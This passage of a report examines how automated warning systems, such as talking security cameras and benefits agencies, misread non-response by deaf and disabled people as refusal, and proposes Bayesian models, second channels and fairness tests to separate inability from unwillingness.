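It has no entry for "ignored repeated warnings" either, and no operator is known to have used those words about an AI camera, though they would be natural to say after three warnings have failed. The air-defence coordinator on the Vincennes used the same word about flight 655.

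In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, Paul Taylor, a former police officer, tested how much officers rely on what a dispatcher tells them by putting 306 serving officers through a firearms simulator. According to Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*, all of them heard about a possible trespass by a man peering into the windows of a house. A third heard nothing more, another third also heard that he appeared to be holding a gun, and the rest heard that he appeared to be talking on a phone.

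The officers then saw a man with his hand in his jacket pocket. For about half of them, he suddenly pulled out a phone and pointed it at them, and for the others he pulled out a gun. These are the results for officers who saw the phone:

| What the dispatcher had added | Share who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% |
| Nothing | 28% |
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% |

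Each percentage is based on only about 50 officers, and officers may act differently on the street than in a simulator. Taylor also tested a false report about an object, not a report of disobedience, so his results cannot show how much "ignored repeated warnings" would affect an officer. They do make it plausible that a few words would matter, and that accurate words could protect someone. For example, an operator who says "he may not have heard us" gives the officers an innocent explanation before they arrive.

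Wrongly reassuring officers can delay their response to a real threat. Every officer who saw the gun opened fire, but Taylor noticed that those who had expected a phone did so much later. An operator should therefore report what they have seen, such as a man not reacting to any sound, rather than assure officers that he is harmless.

Officers can also keep to a dispatcher's label after they have seen the situation for themselves. Council on Criminal Justice (2024) cites research by Gillooly which found that, on calls about mental health or public assault, officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to rate the call as high priority if the dispatch centre had already done so.

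### Police commands to deaf people

Oklahoma City police killed Magdiel Sanchez in 2017 while his neighbours shouted that he could not hear. Sergeant Christopher Barnes shot him five times. Sanchez did not speak and had no criminal record, according to NonDoc (2017). The case involved no camera or automated warning, but it shows what can happen when officers reach someone who has not responded.

In December 2017 the district attorney, David Prater, declined to charge either officer. According to CHAT News Today's *Prosecutor declines to charge officer in deaf man’s killing*, he reasoned that Sanchez had approached aggressively with the pipe he was carrying and that Barnes fired in self-defence. The decision depended on what Barnes could reasonably believe at that moment, not on whether Sanchez had understood the commands, so a killing can be lawful even if the person never had a chance to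 comply.

Mic's *Police shooting of deaf man shows, yet again, how police fail people* describes how a Seattle officer shot and killed John T. Williams, a woodcarver who was deaf in one ear, after he did not respond to orders to drop his carving knife. In August 2016, a North Carolina state trooper killed Daniel Harris, a deaf 29-year-old who had not pulled over for a traffic stop.

A deaf person's attempt to explain can make things worse. Talila Lewis is an organiser with HEARD, a non-profit that keeps a database of police violence against deaf people. Lewis told Mic that in many of its cases, police had read attempts to communicate as aggression. An officer quoted by Above the Law recalled that in his first year on the job, he almost shot a deaf man who was reaching into his jacket for a laminated card that said he was deaf. The officer drew his gun and shouted louder. He wrote that after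 26 years he would still draw his gun, but would now also consider that the person might be disabled.

American disability law already requires police to communicate effectively with deaf people. Alex Vitale, a sociologist who studies policing, called compliance "pretty poor across the board" in Route Fifty's *When Police Officers Don't Know About the ADA* (2017).

Nobody has a reliable count of how often American police use force against deaf people. *Disability and Police Violence*, a white paper on news coverage of such cases, explains that no law required police agencies to collect figures on violence involving disabled people. HEARD's database can show that cases recur, but not how common they are.

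The figures people cite cover much broader groups than deaf people, so they can't be used as figures about deafness. Susan Mizner, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told Mic that in most reports, disabled people make up 30% to 50% of those police kill. These reports relied on records requests and news searches, which miss any case where nobody wrote down the disability. A summary from the Senate Special Committee on Aging gives a similar range, 33% to 50%, but it covers people with mental health disabilities and all police uses of force.

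To calculate a rate, researchers would need both a complete list of injured deaf people and the number of deaf people the police encounter. Tapp and Davis (2024), in *Contacts Between Police and the Public, 2022*, estimate that 49.2 million US residents aged 16 or older had contact with the police in one year, and researchers would need to know how many of them were deaf.

### A signed admission in Georgia

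A response that seems cooperative can mislead as badly as silence. *For People with Disabilities on Parole and Probation, Accessible Communication is Essential* (Abid, Dimmick and Resendes, 2022) tells the story of "Mike", a deafblind man with limited vision who was on probation in Georgia. This is one side's account, because all three writers work for the ACLU, which represented deaf people in a lawsuit against Georgia's supervision agency.

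At a routine meeting in late 2020, Mike's probation officer used a sign language interpreter on a laptop to tell him that he had to take a drug test. Mike struggled to see the interpreter. After the test, the officer stopped using the laptop and wrote to him in English, which he could not understand. The officer then told him he had to sign a form admitting that he had violated his probation, so he signed it.

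Police took him to jail, where the officer held the laptop up to a thick glass partition. The screen wobbled and reflected the light. Mike signed a second document admitting the violation and agreeing to two months in jail. The officer did not have the whole form interpreted or tell him that he could refuse to sign. The court received the signed confession with no indication that Mike had not understood it.

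Another client, "Jill", went back to prison partly for a recorded failure to attend drug treatment. According to the ACLU, she had contacted several programmes, but all of them turned her away because they would not provide sign language interpreters.

The agency settled the lawsuit in 2024. It agreed to assess each deaf person's communication needs at the start of supervision, write a plan for meeting them and train its staff, according to the National Association of the Deaf. The agency denies that it broke the law, according to the ACLU's plain-language version of the settlement. The ACLU's *We Fought for Deaf People on Probation and Parole in Georgia* adds that video interpretation must now be clear and not confined to a small phone screen.

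Mike's officer had met him in person and knew he was deafblind, yet still produced a false record of what Mike had understood. A camera operator usually knows much less about the person on the screen. A log of three warnings, like Mike's signature, proves that a procedure took place but not that the person understood it.

### Cautions from the security trade

Security specialists have raised several of these problems, though seldom with disabled people in mind. In Security Management, Sam Tyner-Monroe of the law firm Manatt warns that an AI system that acts in steps can build on an early mistake, so its owner needs records that show where it went wrong. With a talking camera, the early mistake might be the assumption that someone heard the first message, and the second message, final warning and alarm would all depend on that assumption.

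Brian Allen, a lawyer who advises companies on technology, argues that having "a human in the loop" is not enough, and that a company also has to decide when the human joins, why at that point, and what should make them act. An agent who joins after the final warning sees a person who has apparently defied three orders, while one who joins after the first has seen less apparent defiance and still has time to send a member of staff.

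Jeffrey Slotnick, a security consultant, points out that these systems learn what is "normal" and "suspicious" from imperfect data. Alarm.com advises customers to avoid using its warnings where many people pass by and to run them at quiet times to reduce mistaken alerts. Fewer innocent people would then hear a warning, but this would not help the deaf woman waiting alone at night.

The article's best case for AI cameras is the theft of crown jewels from the Louvre in October 2025. Guards took up to eight minutes to switch to the right video feed, and the police arrived 30 seconds after the thieves had fled. Software that watched every feed could have alerted the guards sooner. It would only have needed to detect the break-in, without interpreting how anyone responded to a spoken warning.

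Lawyers quoted in the article expect courts to hold a company responsible for what its AI does. They cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund its chatbot had offered. A property owner would therefore struggle to blame the camera for a wrongful call to the police, although it would be harder to decide who was responsible for what the officers then did. Jey Kumarasamy, another lawyer, recommends starting with systems that have few tools and permissions. For a talking camera, that could mean letting the software give a warning but having a person watch the video before deciding whether to call the police.

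## Training systems to tell inability from refusal

A talking camera can detect that someone is still in the car park after a warning, but not why. Telling a person who won't cooperate from one who can't is a fairly basic skill, and some animals seem to have it. In *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (Schünemann, Keller and colleagues, 2021), an experimenter fed 51 dogs treats through a gap in a transparent partition. She then either pulled a treat back on purpose, seemed to drop it by accident, or found the gap blocked. Each time, the treat ended up on the floor on her side, where the dog could walk round and get it. The dogs hesitated longest when she had withheld it deliberately. Human infants also respond differently to unwilling and unable adults by the end of their first year, according to *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*.

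The dogs may have learned which movements go with a refusal without understanding intentions. But they could see how the treat failed to arrive. A camera that checks only whether someone is still there doesn't record that kind of evidence, and training can't supply it. A system needs a way to represent the possible causes of noncompliance and evidence that distinguishes between them.

### A model with hidden causes

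A system can treat the four conditions of compliance as hidden variables, which it cannot observe but can estimate. Each condition either holds or does not, so there are 16 combinations. The person complies when all four hold and refuses when only willingness is missing. The other 14 combinations are all forms of inability.

Let *r* be the probability that the person received the challenge, *u* the probability that they understood it if they received it, and *a* the probability that they could do what it asked if they understood it. The probability that they could have complied is then *c* = *r* × *u* × *a*. Summing over the combinations gives the probability of silence for a person with a given intent:

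P(silence) = *c* × P(silence if able to comply) + (1 − *c*) × P(silence if unable)

The system calculates this once for people with bad intent and once for innocent people, then divides the first result by the second to get the likelihood ratio for Bayes' rule.

The invented loudspeaker example supplies numbers. One person in a hundred means harm. Among people who can comply, 80% of the ill-intentioned and 2% of the innocent stay put, and among those who cannot, 95% and 90% do. If *c* is 95% for everyone, the probability of silence is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.81 for the ill-intentioned and, as before, 0.064 for the innocent. The ratio is about 12.6, which gives the same 11% as the earlier average over the whole population. Other values of *c* give very different answers:

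| Probability that the person could have complied | Probability of bad intent after silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 29% |
| 99% | 22% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 0% | 1% |

A system that ignores inability uses the first row for everyone. Allowing a 1% chance that the person could not comply lowers the estimate by about a quarter.

The model also estimates why people were silent. When *c* is 95%, about 62% of those who stay are innocent people who could not have complied, 26% are innocent people who could have, and 11% mean harm. Keeping *r*, *u* and *a* separate helps because each failure needs a different remedy. A sign may help someone who did not hear, a translation may help someone who did not understand, and someone who cannot do the task needs a different one.

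Accounting for hidden variables, such as whether a person can hear, also corrects the estimate of intent after repeated warnings. Suppose that people who can hear decide afresh at each warning, while those who stayed because they could not comply with the first continue to stay. The probability of bad intent is then 13% after two ignored warnings, 11% after three and 3% after ten. A system that multiplied the odds by 40 each time would reach 99.8% after three. The correct figure eventually falls because ill-intentioned people who can hear gradually leave, until nearly everyone who remains is someone who did not hear the warnings. By this calculation, a person who has stayed through three warnings is no more suspicious than one who has stayed through one.

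A system can also fail to recognize a response that a person has given. Dysarthria, a group of disorders affecting control of the muscles used in speech, can make a clear answer unintelligible to software. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that speech recognition often gets more than 30% of words wrong for people with moderate dysarthria and more than 60% for people with severe dysarthria. An automated phone line might record that such a caller gave no valid answer. A designer can account for this by adding a variable for whether the system registered the response.

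### Inferring goals from flawed actions

The loudspeaker model is a simple case of inferring what someone wants from what they do, a problem researchers have worked on for years. A common approach, inverse planning, starts with a model of how a person with a given goal would act, then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from actions to goals. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes how these models treat beliefs, goals, intentions and perceptions as hidden variables that jointly explain behaviour.

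In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), for example, an agent forms beliefs from what it observes and tends to choose the action those beliefs suggest is the most efficient way to reach its goal. An observer scores each combination of goal and beliefs by multiplying that combination's prior probability by the probability of every action the agent took, and sums over the possible states of the world. In the car park, a person might stay because they want to steal and have heard the warning, or because they want a taxi and believe nobody has spoken. The second explanation is far more common if many people cannot hear.

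Some of this work deals with people who plan badly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences together with false beliefs and biases, such as giving in to temptation. In simple grid worlds, its conclusions resembled those of human judges. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models agents that plan only a little way ahead. The method can infer an agent's goal even when the agent backtracks or makes an irreversible mistake. An observer who assumed competent planning might conclude that such an agent never wanted the goal.

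The closest working example to the problem of inability comes from assistive robotics. Some people with severe motor impairments control a wheelchair by breathing through a straw, using hard and soft sips and puffs as commands. It is easy to produce the wrong one. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, wrote a formula for what the person was trying to do:

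P(action | recorded breath) ∝ P(action) × Σ P(recorded breath | intended breath) × P(intended breath | action)

The sum runs over every breath the person might have intended. The last term accounts for failures of understanding, where someone misremembers which breath produces which action, and the term before it accounts for failures of ability, where someone knows the right breath but cannot produce it reliably. The researchers estimated both terms separately for each user by showing a command on screen and recording what the person did within five seconds.

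The software intervened only when it was fairly sure the recorded breath was a mistake. One version blocked the mistaken command, and another replaced it with the command the person probably meant. In 360 trials with ten people steering a simulated robot, replacement made them faster and more successful. Trials took longer with blocking than with no help, because people who repeated a mistake made no progress. The paper does not report that any of the ten was disabled, and a wheelchair user has no reason to fake mistakes. Still, the study shows that software can learn an individual's pattern of errors and take it into account.

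Better inference cannot always make up for thin evidence. The 2015 paper found that a few actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived theoretical limits on predicting what an agent will do in new situations from its behaviour alone. People also make errors. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), human accuracy on questions about another person's goals was 86% when that person had true beliefs and 77% when they had false ones. A deaf person who does not know that a voice has told them to leave is an example of someone with false beliefs.

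No one appears to have built a security or fraud system around this kind of model. Anyone building one would have to estimate rates like those in the loudspeaker example from real observations.

### What a second channel adds

If a system learns little by watching someone for longer, it can repeat its message in a different form. The odds that a deaf person who ignored the spoken warning means harm are about 0.0107. Suppose a lit sign then displays the same message, and 85% of ill-intentioned deaf people and 10% of innocent ones ignore it. If the person ignores the sign, the likelihood ratio is 8.5, so the odds rise to 0.0107 × 8.5 = 0.091, a probability of about 8%. If the person leaves, the probability falls to about 0.2%.

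At a probability of 8%, most people who ignore both messages are still innocent. The larger benefit of the sign is to people who leave after reading it and are therefore cleared. Of 500 innocent deaf people, 450 would stay after the spoken warning but only 45 after both messages. If the system accused everyone who remained, its false accusation rate for deaf people would fall from 90% to 9%.

This works only if the two channels fail for different reasons. A sign does not help a deafblind person, and one in English may not help a visitor who could not understand the English voice.

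There is good experimental evidence that an additional message reduces noncompliance. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 5,709 clients of a California public defender's office, all of whom already had a duty to attend court, to receive text reminders or none. Judges issued warrants for missing the first court date against 12.1% of clients without reminders and 9.7% of those with them. Reminders also reduced the share jailed for missed dates from 6.2% to 4.8%. Forgetting or confusion therefore probably caused about a fifth of the warrants in the group without reminders, though the reminders might also have pressured some reluctant people to attend. Earlier trials had mixed results, ranging from a 39% reduction in missed dates to a small, statistically insignificant rise in warrants.

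The office sent messages in Spanish and Vietnamese to clients who needed them, and its software accepted many kinds of confirmation, including a thumbs-up. Even so, only 51% of clients confirmed. Of those who did not, 16.8% received a warrant, compared with 2.9% of those who did. Yet five out of six people who did not confirm received no warrant. Failing to confirm was only about 1.9 times as likely among clients who received a warrant as among those who did not (the likelihood ratio). The office had the wrong number in at least 57 cases, which it learned because the people who got the messages told it.

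### When to act, wait or ask a person

A probability does not settle what to do. Let *p* be the probability of bad intent, *F* the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of missing a real threat. Accusing the person makes sense only if the expected harm of a miss, *p* × *M*, is greater than that of a false accusation, (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a false accusation is twice as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 67%. The same threshold applies to deaf and hearing people, so the rule gives deaf people no special leniency. The estimated probability of refusal falls below the threshold more often for deaf people because their silence is weaker evidence of refusal.

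A system can also pass the case to a person. If that person always reaches the right answer and involving them counts as a loss of *h*, this is the best choice when *p* lies between *h* ÷ *M* and 1 − *h* ÷ *F*. Suppose a false accusation (*F*) counts as a loss of 100 units, a miss (*M*) as 50 and sending a guard to look (*h*) as 2. The guard should then go whenever *p* is between 4% and 98%. The system should leave alone a deaf person who has not responded to the spoken warning only, at about 1%. It should send a guard to check on, rather than accuse, a deaf person who has also not responded to the sign, at 8%, and a hearing person who has not responded to the voice, at 29%.

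Real reviewers, such as Michigan's fraud investigators, make mistakes, and *h* has to include the harm those mistakes cause. The other costs are partly value judgements, and the operator that sets them is usually not the one harmed by a false accusation. An operator that counts only its own losses will set *F* too low.

Waiting is another option, but harm might happen in the meantime. A benefits agency can wait another month for a reply with little harm, while the captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes. Waiting or sending a second message is worth the delay only if some possible response would change the decision.

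Zhang, Killough and colleagues (2026), in *Safety vs. Social Image*, asked 11 disabled people to help design protection against harassment in social virtual reality, where people meet as animated figures called avatars. Although the protection was meant for people like them, several participants worried about punishing someone innocent. One suggested that the software react to a person touching his avatar's cane only after three attempts, since a single touch might be an accident. Another wanted it to give offenders 30 seconds to change an offensive avatar. Zhang and colleagues recommend that such systems detect intent from behaviour over time instead of flagging single acts.

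The scenarios were scripted, and none of the participants was deaf or blind. Repeated behaviour is good evidence of intent only if each act gives new information. Three attempts to grab a cane are unlikely to be three accidents, but three unanswered warnings may all have the same innocent cause. Two participants proposed scoring users on their past behaviour, which could make this problem worse, because someone the software repeatedly misreads would build up a bad record.

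### Watches that treat silence as a call for help

Some smartwatches are instead designed on the assumption that a wearer who does not respond may be unable to. When an Apple Watch detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and displays an alert. If the wearer does not respond and has been still for about a minute, the watch calls emergency services.

The threshold rule explains much of the difference between the watch and the camera. If failing to help an injured person is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary call, the watch should call whenever the probability of injury exceeds about 2%. The wearer also has no obvious reason to refuse to answer. With a camera, silence could mean either hostility or an inability to respond, so the designer has to consider both.

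The watch also uses touch, sound and text before it acts, so a deaf wearer can feel the tap and a blind wearer can hear the alarm. A security company could do the same. It could also choose a response that works whether the person is unable or unwilling to respond, such as sending someone to ask if they need help. This would help a man with dementia who is lost, and it would still let a burglar know that someone had noticed him. A call for help carries some risk, particularly if armed police answer it, so the caller should say that the person may be hurt or unable to respond.

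### Records that teach the wrong lesson

Developers often train software on past cases. If an agency recorded every unanswered letter as fraud, a model trained on its files will learn to treat silence as fraud. The model will appear highly accurate when tested on other files from the same agency, because those files contain the same error.

Machine-learning researchers call a related problem the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes software that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on marks showing which hospital had taken them. The problem is harder to fix when an agency infers guilt from silence, because the agency's labels are wrong, whereas the X-ray labels were right.

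One proposed remedy is to label a past case as fraud only if evidence other than the silence established it, and to leave the rest unlabelled. Another is for an agency to investigate a random sample of people who did not respond and record whether each one had received the letter, understood it and been able to answer. A model could learn from these records why people don't respond, but collecting them would take money and staff time.

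Who labels the data also matters. A hearing person might well label a video of a deaf man walking past a loudspeaker "ignores warning". According to *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026), developers of accessibility data often collect it from disabled people but have outsiders label it. For example, sighted workers label VizWiz, a large collection of pictures from blind people. In the paper's own project, researchers worked with people who stutter to write rules for labelling stuttered speech. In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the broader criticism that few projects examine who decides what counts as a correct label.

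Disabled people are often missing from the data. In *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a data scientist recalls finding speech recordings that could not be analysed. A colleague said they most likely came from people with speech disabilities. Nobody could confirm this or had a plan for handling the recordings, so the data scientist left them out. Removing unusable data is normal when preparing a dataset, but here it probably excluded the people for whom the system worked worst.

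Artificial data might fill the gap, but they can misrepresent the people they are meant to stand for. Anuprabha, Gurugubelli and Vuppala (2025), in *Fairness in Dysarthric Speech Synthesis*, used voice-cloning software to make additional recordings in the style of people with dysarthria, then trained a speech recogniser on real recordings alone or on both kinds:

| Severity of dysarthria | Words wrong, real recordings only | Words wrong, real and cloned recordings |
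|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.0% | 36.7% |
| Middle | 89.1% | 94.2% |
| High | 87.5% | 94.2% |

The clones improved recognition for the speaker with mild dysarthria and worsened it for the others. A likely reason is that the cloning software made severely affected speech clearer than it really was. Each severity level had only one test speaker, so the exact figures could easily differ for other people.

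Developers also use language models to simulate users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more uniform and cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that simulated users were least accurate at representing speakers of African American and Indian English. A system trained on these simulated users would get too few examples of innocent noncompliance, especially from people who speak differently from the majority.

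When a model imitates a disabled person, people may also mistake the simulated impairment for real experience. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) reviews this criticism and another, that disability simulations can even lower people's opinion of what disabled people can do. Its tool shows designers the assumptions behind each simulated user and lets them edit these, and it does not present the result as a disabled person's testimony. Simulation can help developers find faults cheaply, but they need to test with real people to learn how often a fault occurs.

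### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so errors on a small group have little effect on the result. The loudspeaker system that accuses everyone who stays silent is wrong about 2% of innocent people who can hear and 90% of those who cannot, or 6.4% overall. Suppose another model wrongly accuses 7% and 15% of these groups, or 7.4% overall. Ordinary training favours the first model, though most people would probably call the second fairer.

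Worst-group training, usually called group distributionally robust optimisation, chooses the model whose worst group does best:

minimise over models: the largest average error in any group

By this measure the second model is better, because its worst figure is 15%, compared with 90% for the first. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) describes the same goal as preparing for the least favourable mix of groups the system might encounter, which always consists entirely of the group with the highest error.

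Developers have shown that the method can work, though not on this problem. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a small trial on mathematics problems, the method raised a language model's success rate on its worst group of problems from 33.9% to 39.6%. Delzer and Bender compared several correction methods on scarce, heavily unbalanced image data. Many needed labels for each example's group, which developers rarely have, and software for finding the groups automatically worked poorly. The small groups also had too few examples for the researchers to choose the best settings reliably. The most consistent method added altered copies of images to break the misleading association, and did not need group labels.

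Worst-group training also cannot correct false labels or supply missing evidence. If an agency's files list every silent deaf person as guilty, a model that accuses all of them makes no recorded errors in that group, so the training has no errors to reduce. And when innocent and ill-intentioned deaf people respond to a spoken warning in almost the same way, a model that has only their silence to go on must either accuse both groups or clear both. A lit sign would help more than any change to the training, because deaf people could see the warning and respond to it.

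### Attackers who pretend

The main security objection is that attackers will learn to fake inability. If a camera system let people press a button marked "I cannot hear", burglars would press it. Suppose 1% of people had bad intent, and 50% of them pressed the button, compared with 5% of innocent people. Pressing it would then raise the probability of bad intent from 1% to about 9%, so an honest deaf person would look more suspicious for pressing it.

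The problem comes from treating inability as an exemption. A system can instead repeat its request through a second channel, such as a sign. A burglar who pretends not to hear a spoken warning still has to respond to the sign. If he leaves, the warning has worked, and if he stays, he has lost his excuse. Pretending gains him perhaps half a minute, which may be enough for a quick theft, but he could have gained the same time by ignoring the voice. Systems can also lock a door or record video without deciding what anyone intends.

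The objection is stronger online, where one person can run thousands of programs that all claim to be disabled. An alternative to a puzzle therefore has to require some effort or computing time for each attempt, as an emailed link or a short calculation does. Attackers also adapt, so an operator cannot estimate the response rates once and rely on them for years. There appear to be no figures on how often intruders pretend to be deaf or confused, so it is hard to say how much security an operator would lose.

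### Estimating inability without identifying disabled people

Another objection is that to allow for disability, a system has to guess who is disabled. Such guesses are intrusive, and current software is not good at them. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) gave 15 AI models pictures of people, with and without a suggestion that the person might have a disability. In the paper's example, someone working at a tidy desk became "withdrawn and tense" once the prompt mentioned mental health. The suggestion led to unsupported interpretations in 3% to 94% of descriptions, depending on the model. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, though it often declined to give a full description. Better prompts and further training reduced the problem substantially. Visible clues are not dependable either, since Tang and colleagues note that AI models can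 fail to recognise a white cane.

A system can make much of the correction without knowing anything about the individual. *Towards equitable artificial intelligence for deaf and hard of hearing* (Loughrey, Brosens and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 5% of the world's population has significant hearing loss. Many of those people could hear a loudspeaker, and the share varies with age, so an operator would need a better local figure. But in the loudspeaker example, a 5% allowance for everyone cut the estimate of bad intent by more than half.

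A system can also collect evidence of whether its message reached the person, which doesn't require a diagnosis. A camera could measure whether traffic noise drowned out its speaker. An agency can check whether a letter came back undelivered, as one to Michelle Davison did in Michigan, or whether someone has logged in since it posted a questionnaire.

For worst-group training, developers need to know who belongs to which group, but only while they are building the model. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) describes a version that protects the privacy of people in the training data and gives the finished model no access to group labels. Volunteers could therefore disclose a disability to the developers without every later user having to do so. Developers would still have to persuade enough people to volunteer. Loughrey and colleagues recommend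 involving deaf and disabled people in the research, partly because their needs differ so much.

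## Testing for false accusations

Developers who try to make a system allow for inability still have to find out whether they succeeded. The figure to check is each group's false accusation rate, the share of its innocent members whom the system accuses. An overall rate can hide a large gap between groups, and it can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong product. Take 10,000 innocent people, of whom 100 cannot hear, and three invented systems:

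| | Accused among 9,900 who can hear | Accused among 100 who cannot | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 198 (2%) | 2 (2%) | 2.0% |
| System B | 110 (1.1%) | 90 (90%) | 2.0% |
| System C | 60 (0.6%) | 90 (90%) | 1.5% |

A buyer who saw only the last column would think A and B equally good and would choose C, which accuses nine out of ten people who cannot hear. Accuracy is an even worse guide when few people mean harm. If one person in a hundred does, a system that never accuses anyone is right 99% of the time. That system would also pass every test for false accusations, so testers also need to report what share of the people who mean harm a system catches.

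Outside a test, an operator rarely knows how many innocent people it challenged. In a trial, the tester recruits the volunteers and knows they mean no harm, so this number is easy to calculate, but finding enough volunteers is difficult.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a system accuses none of the *n* deaf volunteers who try it. The true rate could still be well above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that all *n* people pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

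upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large

| People tested, none accused | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ruling out a false accusation rate above 1% takes about 300 people who cannot hear the warning, or about 475 if the system wrongly accuses one of them. Perhaps 5% of the general public cannot hear it, so a tester who recruited from the public would need about 6,000 volunteers to find 300 such people. Recruiting deaf people directly would take far fewer volunteers.

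Small tests are still worth running because they usually expose large faults. If a system accuses 90% of innocent deaf people, it has a 99% chance of accusing at least one of two deaf volunteers. If it accuses 15%, the chance is only 28%. A false accusation in a two-person test is therefore informative, but passing the test is almost no evidence that the system is safe.

Testing the same person again does not solve the problem. Ten people who each sit through 30 warnings produce 300 results, but a person's hearing, language and habits are the same each time. Statisticians make a rough correction for this:

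effective number of people = total trials ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of trials per person, and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 trials give about as much information as testing 19 people once each, so even with no false accusations in the test, a true rate of up to about 15% is plausible. If *ρ* is 1, the trials give only as much information as testing ten people once each.

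Each group also needs its own sample, since results from 300 deaf volunteers don't show how a system treats blind people. Jutta Treviranus, who directs a Canadian centre for inclusive design, raises a more basic objection in *We Count*, a talk to a W3C workshop on machine learning. The usual fairness check compares a group that has clear boundaries with a default group. Treviranus argues that disabled people have no common identifier in data. They share a distance from the average, so many fall between the groups that testers choose. *Outlier bias*, a paper on how AI classifies curb ramps, similarly criticizes research on bias for focusing on systematic errors and overlooking the harm done when software cannot handle exceptions.

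Group rates are still useful. A false accusation rate of 90% for deaf people is a serious fault, even if the group's boundaries are unclear. But those unclear boundaries are a good reason to add a test that doesn't depend on sorting people into groups.

### Blocking the signal on purpose

A tester can find out directly whether a system considers that its message may not have arrived. For a talking camera, the test could work like this:

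1. Ask innocent volunteers to wait in a car park for five minutes, whatever they hear.
2. For each volunteer, decide at random whether to leave the loudspeaker connected or unplug it.
3. Record how suspicious the system becomes, or which step of its escalation sequence it reaches.

Everyone stays, so the main difference between the two halves is whether the warning reached them. In the loudspeaker example from the start of this report, silence raised the probability of bad intent from 1% to 29% among people who could hear. When the loudspeaker is unplugged, silence isn't evidence of intent, so the estimate should stay at about 1%. If it rises to 29% in both halves, the system is assuming, without checking, that people heard every warning it sent.

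A fair test depends on how the tester blocks the signal. A system with its own microphone could detect an unplugged speaker or heavy traffic noise, but not earplugs hidden under a hat. With earplugs, it would be unfair to demand different estimates for the two halves unless the volunteers behave differently, for instance because those who hear the voice look up. The tester can still demand that the system allow for the possibility that a person didn't hear the voice. With a 5% allowance for people who cannot comply, the estimate after silence should be about 11% in both halves, instead of 29%.

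The test needs a fair number of volunteers because it checks whether the two halves respond alike. If the system raises an alarm on 40 of 50 people in each half, the true difference could still be as much as about 16 percentage points in either direction. With 200 people in each half and the same alarm rate, that margin shrinks to about eight points.

The blocked-signal test can use any volunteers, so nobody has to disclose a disability. A hearing person standing under a loudspeaker that isn't working misses the announcement, as a deaf person would. But hearing volunteers have no experience of noticing a strobe light instead of a voice, or of explaining deafness to a guard. The test finds one fault easily, but disabled testers are still needed to find the others.

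Other systems would be even easier to test. A benefits agency could create dummy claimants who never answer its questionnaires, and deliver the questionnaires to only half of them. The MiDAS rules led to a finding of fraud whenever no answer arrived in time, so they would have treated both halves identically, and Michigan could have discovered this before it accused any real claimants. A website could stop its puzzle from loading for some test visitors and check whether it still marks them as bots. No company that sells these systems appears to have published such a test.

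### Changing one thing at a time

A blocked signal shows what happens when reception fails. To measure the effect of the other conditions, a tester can present the same challenge in two versions that differ in a single respect:

| What changes | What stays the same | Condition under test |
|---|---|---|
| A voice speaks English or Spanish | Volume, meaning, time allowed | Understanding |
| The message comes from a voice or a lit sign | Language, wording, time allowed | Reception |
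| People have 10 or 30 days to answer a letter | Wording, language, delivery | Ability to respond |

Suppose 100 innocent visitors who speak mainly Spanish each hear the spoken warning in both English and Spanish, on different days. The system accuses 30 of them only after the English warning, three only after the Spanish one and five after both. The false accusation rate is 35% in English and 8% in Spanish. The 67 people who got the same result twice provide no evidence about whether language made a difference. If it made none, the other 33 would be expected to split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 30 to 3 would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 such trials.

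People learn from the first warning, so half of them should hear the Spanish version first. If repeating the test would make no sense, for example because the person already knows what a letter says, the tester can randomly assign each person to one version, though this takes more people.

Testers can also reveal prejudice in the model by varying the description of the person, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did when they gave chat assistants the same questions with different user biographies. Varying the challenge instead shows how much of the apparent refusal was inability, so a designer knows what to fix.

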